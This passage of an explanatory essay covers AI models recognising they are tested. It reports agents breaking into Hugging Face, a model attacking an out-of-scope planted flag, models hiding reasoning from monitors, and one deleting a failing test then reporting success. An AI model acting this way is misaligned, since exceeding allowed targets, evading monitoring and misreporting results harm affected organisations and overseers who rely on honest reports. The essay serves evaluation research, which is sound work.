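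In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said the incident centred on difficult problems from a test called ExploitGym. OpenAI later gave models similar problems and planted a second "flag", a code that counts as proof of success, outside the target they were supposed to attack. At its highest reasoning effort, the model Sol made a substantial attack on the planted flag in 55.4% of runs, while another model, Astra, never did. Reward-seeking could explain Sol's attacks, but so could a simpler learned habit of cheating.

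Knowledge of a monitor can also affect a model's reasoning. Haskins, Chughtai and Engels found that models trained on documents describing a monitor revealed less in their reasoning, but they caution that this training exposed the models to such documents in a more concentrated form than normal.

### Tests built from real usage

Developers can make a test harder to recognise by building it from real conversations. For Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks by its own staff, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had the new model write a replacement. Another model simulated the software tools. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that models mention tests about as often in such simulations as in real use, unlike in traditional tests. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the simulations usually predicted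 the new rate better than the old rate did.

The simulation seems to have been less convincing to Astra. It mentioned being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations, but those came from a mixture of models, so the comparison is not clean. OpenAI also gave Sol pairs of real and simulated work and asked it to pick the real one. Sol picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%.

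Perfectly realistic tests would not remove models' suspicion that they are being tested either. In real coding work, the six models Hsu and Arnesen studied mentioned being evaluated between 4.6% and 23.5% of the time. A commenter in the online discussion of OpenAI's simulation paper suggests that tool errors and unexpected changes to files can prompt such remarks in both tests and real work.

Simulations are also poor at finding rare behaviour. If a model did something dangerous once in every 100,000 tasks, a run of 54,218 tasks would have about a 42% chance of including at least one case. Outside evaluators generally cannot build these tests, because developers hold the private conversations.

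Sometimes the developer's best option is to discount a test. In October 2025, Anthropic declined to publish full results from one set of extreme scenarios, including blackmail and attempted murder, because Claude Haiku 4.5 had so often remarked that they were tests. Anthropic explained that it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations of that kind (quoted in Willison, 2025).

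### Checking what models do in use

Researchers who study deployed models don't need to build a convincing imitation of real use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce, a research organisation. Around 2% of sessions contained severe cases of evading monitoring, and around 2% contained severe cases of misrepresenting success. In one session, the model deleted a test that it could not convert, then reported that it had converted the set.

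But these checks find a problem only after it has happened, and only if the monitor can recognise it. For example, OpenAI's monitors missed Astra's poor work on safety research. Astra's lower monitorability also makes monitors that rely on Astra's reasoning more likely to miss such problems.

Developers can use what they find in deployment to write better tests. After incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI built tests from the failures it had observed, and reports that improving on these tests led to safer behaviour in use. Safer behaviour in use is better evidence than a higher test score alone. Still, developers who use those tests to improve a model need held-out ones to check the result. Outsiders may soon be better able to judge how well OpenAI's tests work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026, describes a six-week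 arrangement for Transluce staff to examine OpenAI's internal alignment tests on site.

### Models and observed people

The doctors in Tanzania also behaved differently when observed, and the size of the change varied with the situation, as it did for the models. Hiding the measurement can help in both cases, by using an actor who poses as a patient for doctors and a test that resembles real work for models.

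However, a doctor being observed still has a real patient to treat, while a model that recognises a test may conclude that the patient is not real, which can make it less careful. The Hawthorne effect usually raises measured performance, so researchers have some idea of which way to correct for it, but evaluation awareness has moved results in both directions.

The doctors also got used to the researcher after 10 to 15 consultations. A model that starts each test with no memory of the last one cannot get used to testing in this way, and newer models have become more likely to recognise tests. But researchers can give the same model the same situation thousands of times and change only one line, whereas Leonard and Masatu could not have a doctor see the same patient for the first time again with nobody watching.
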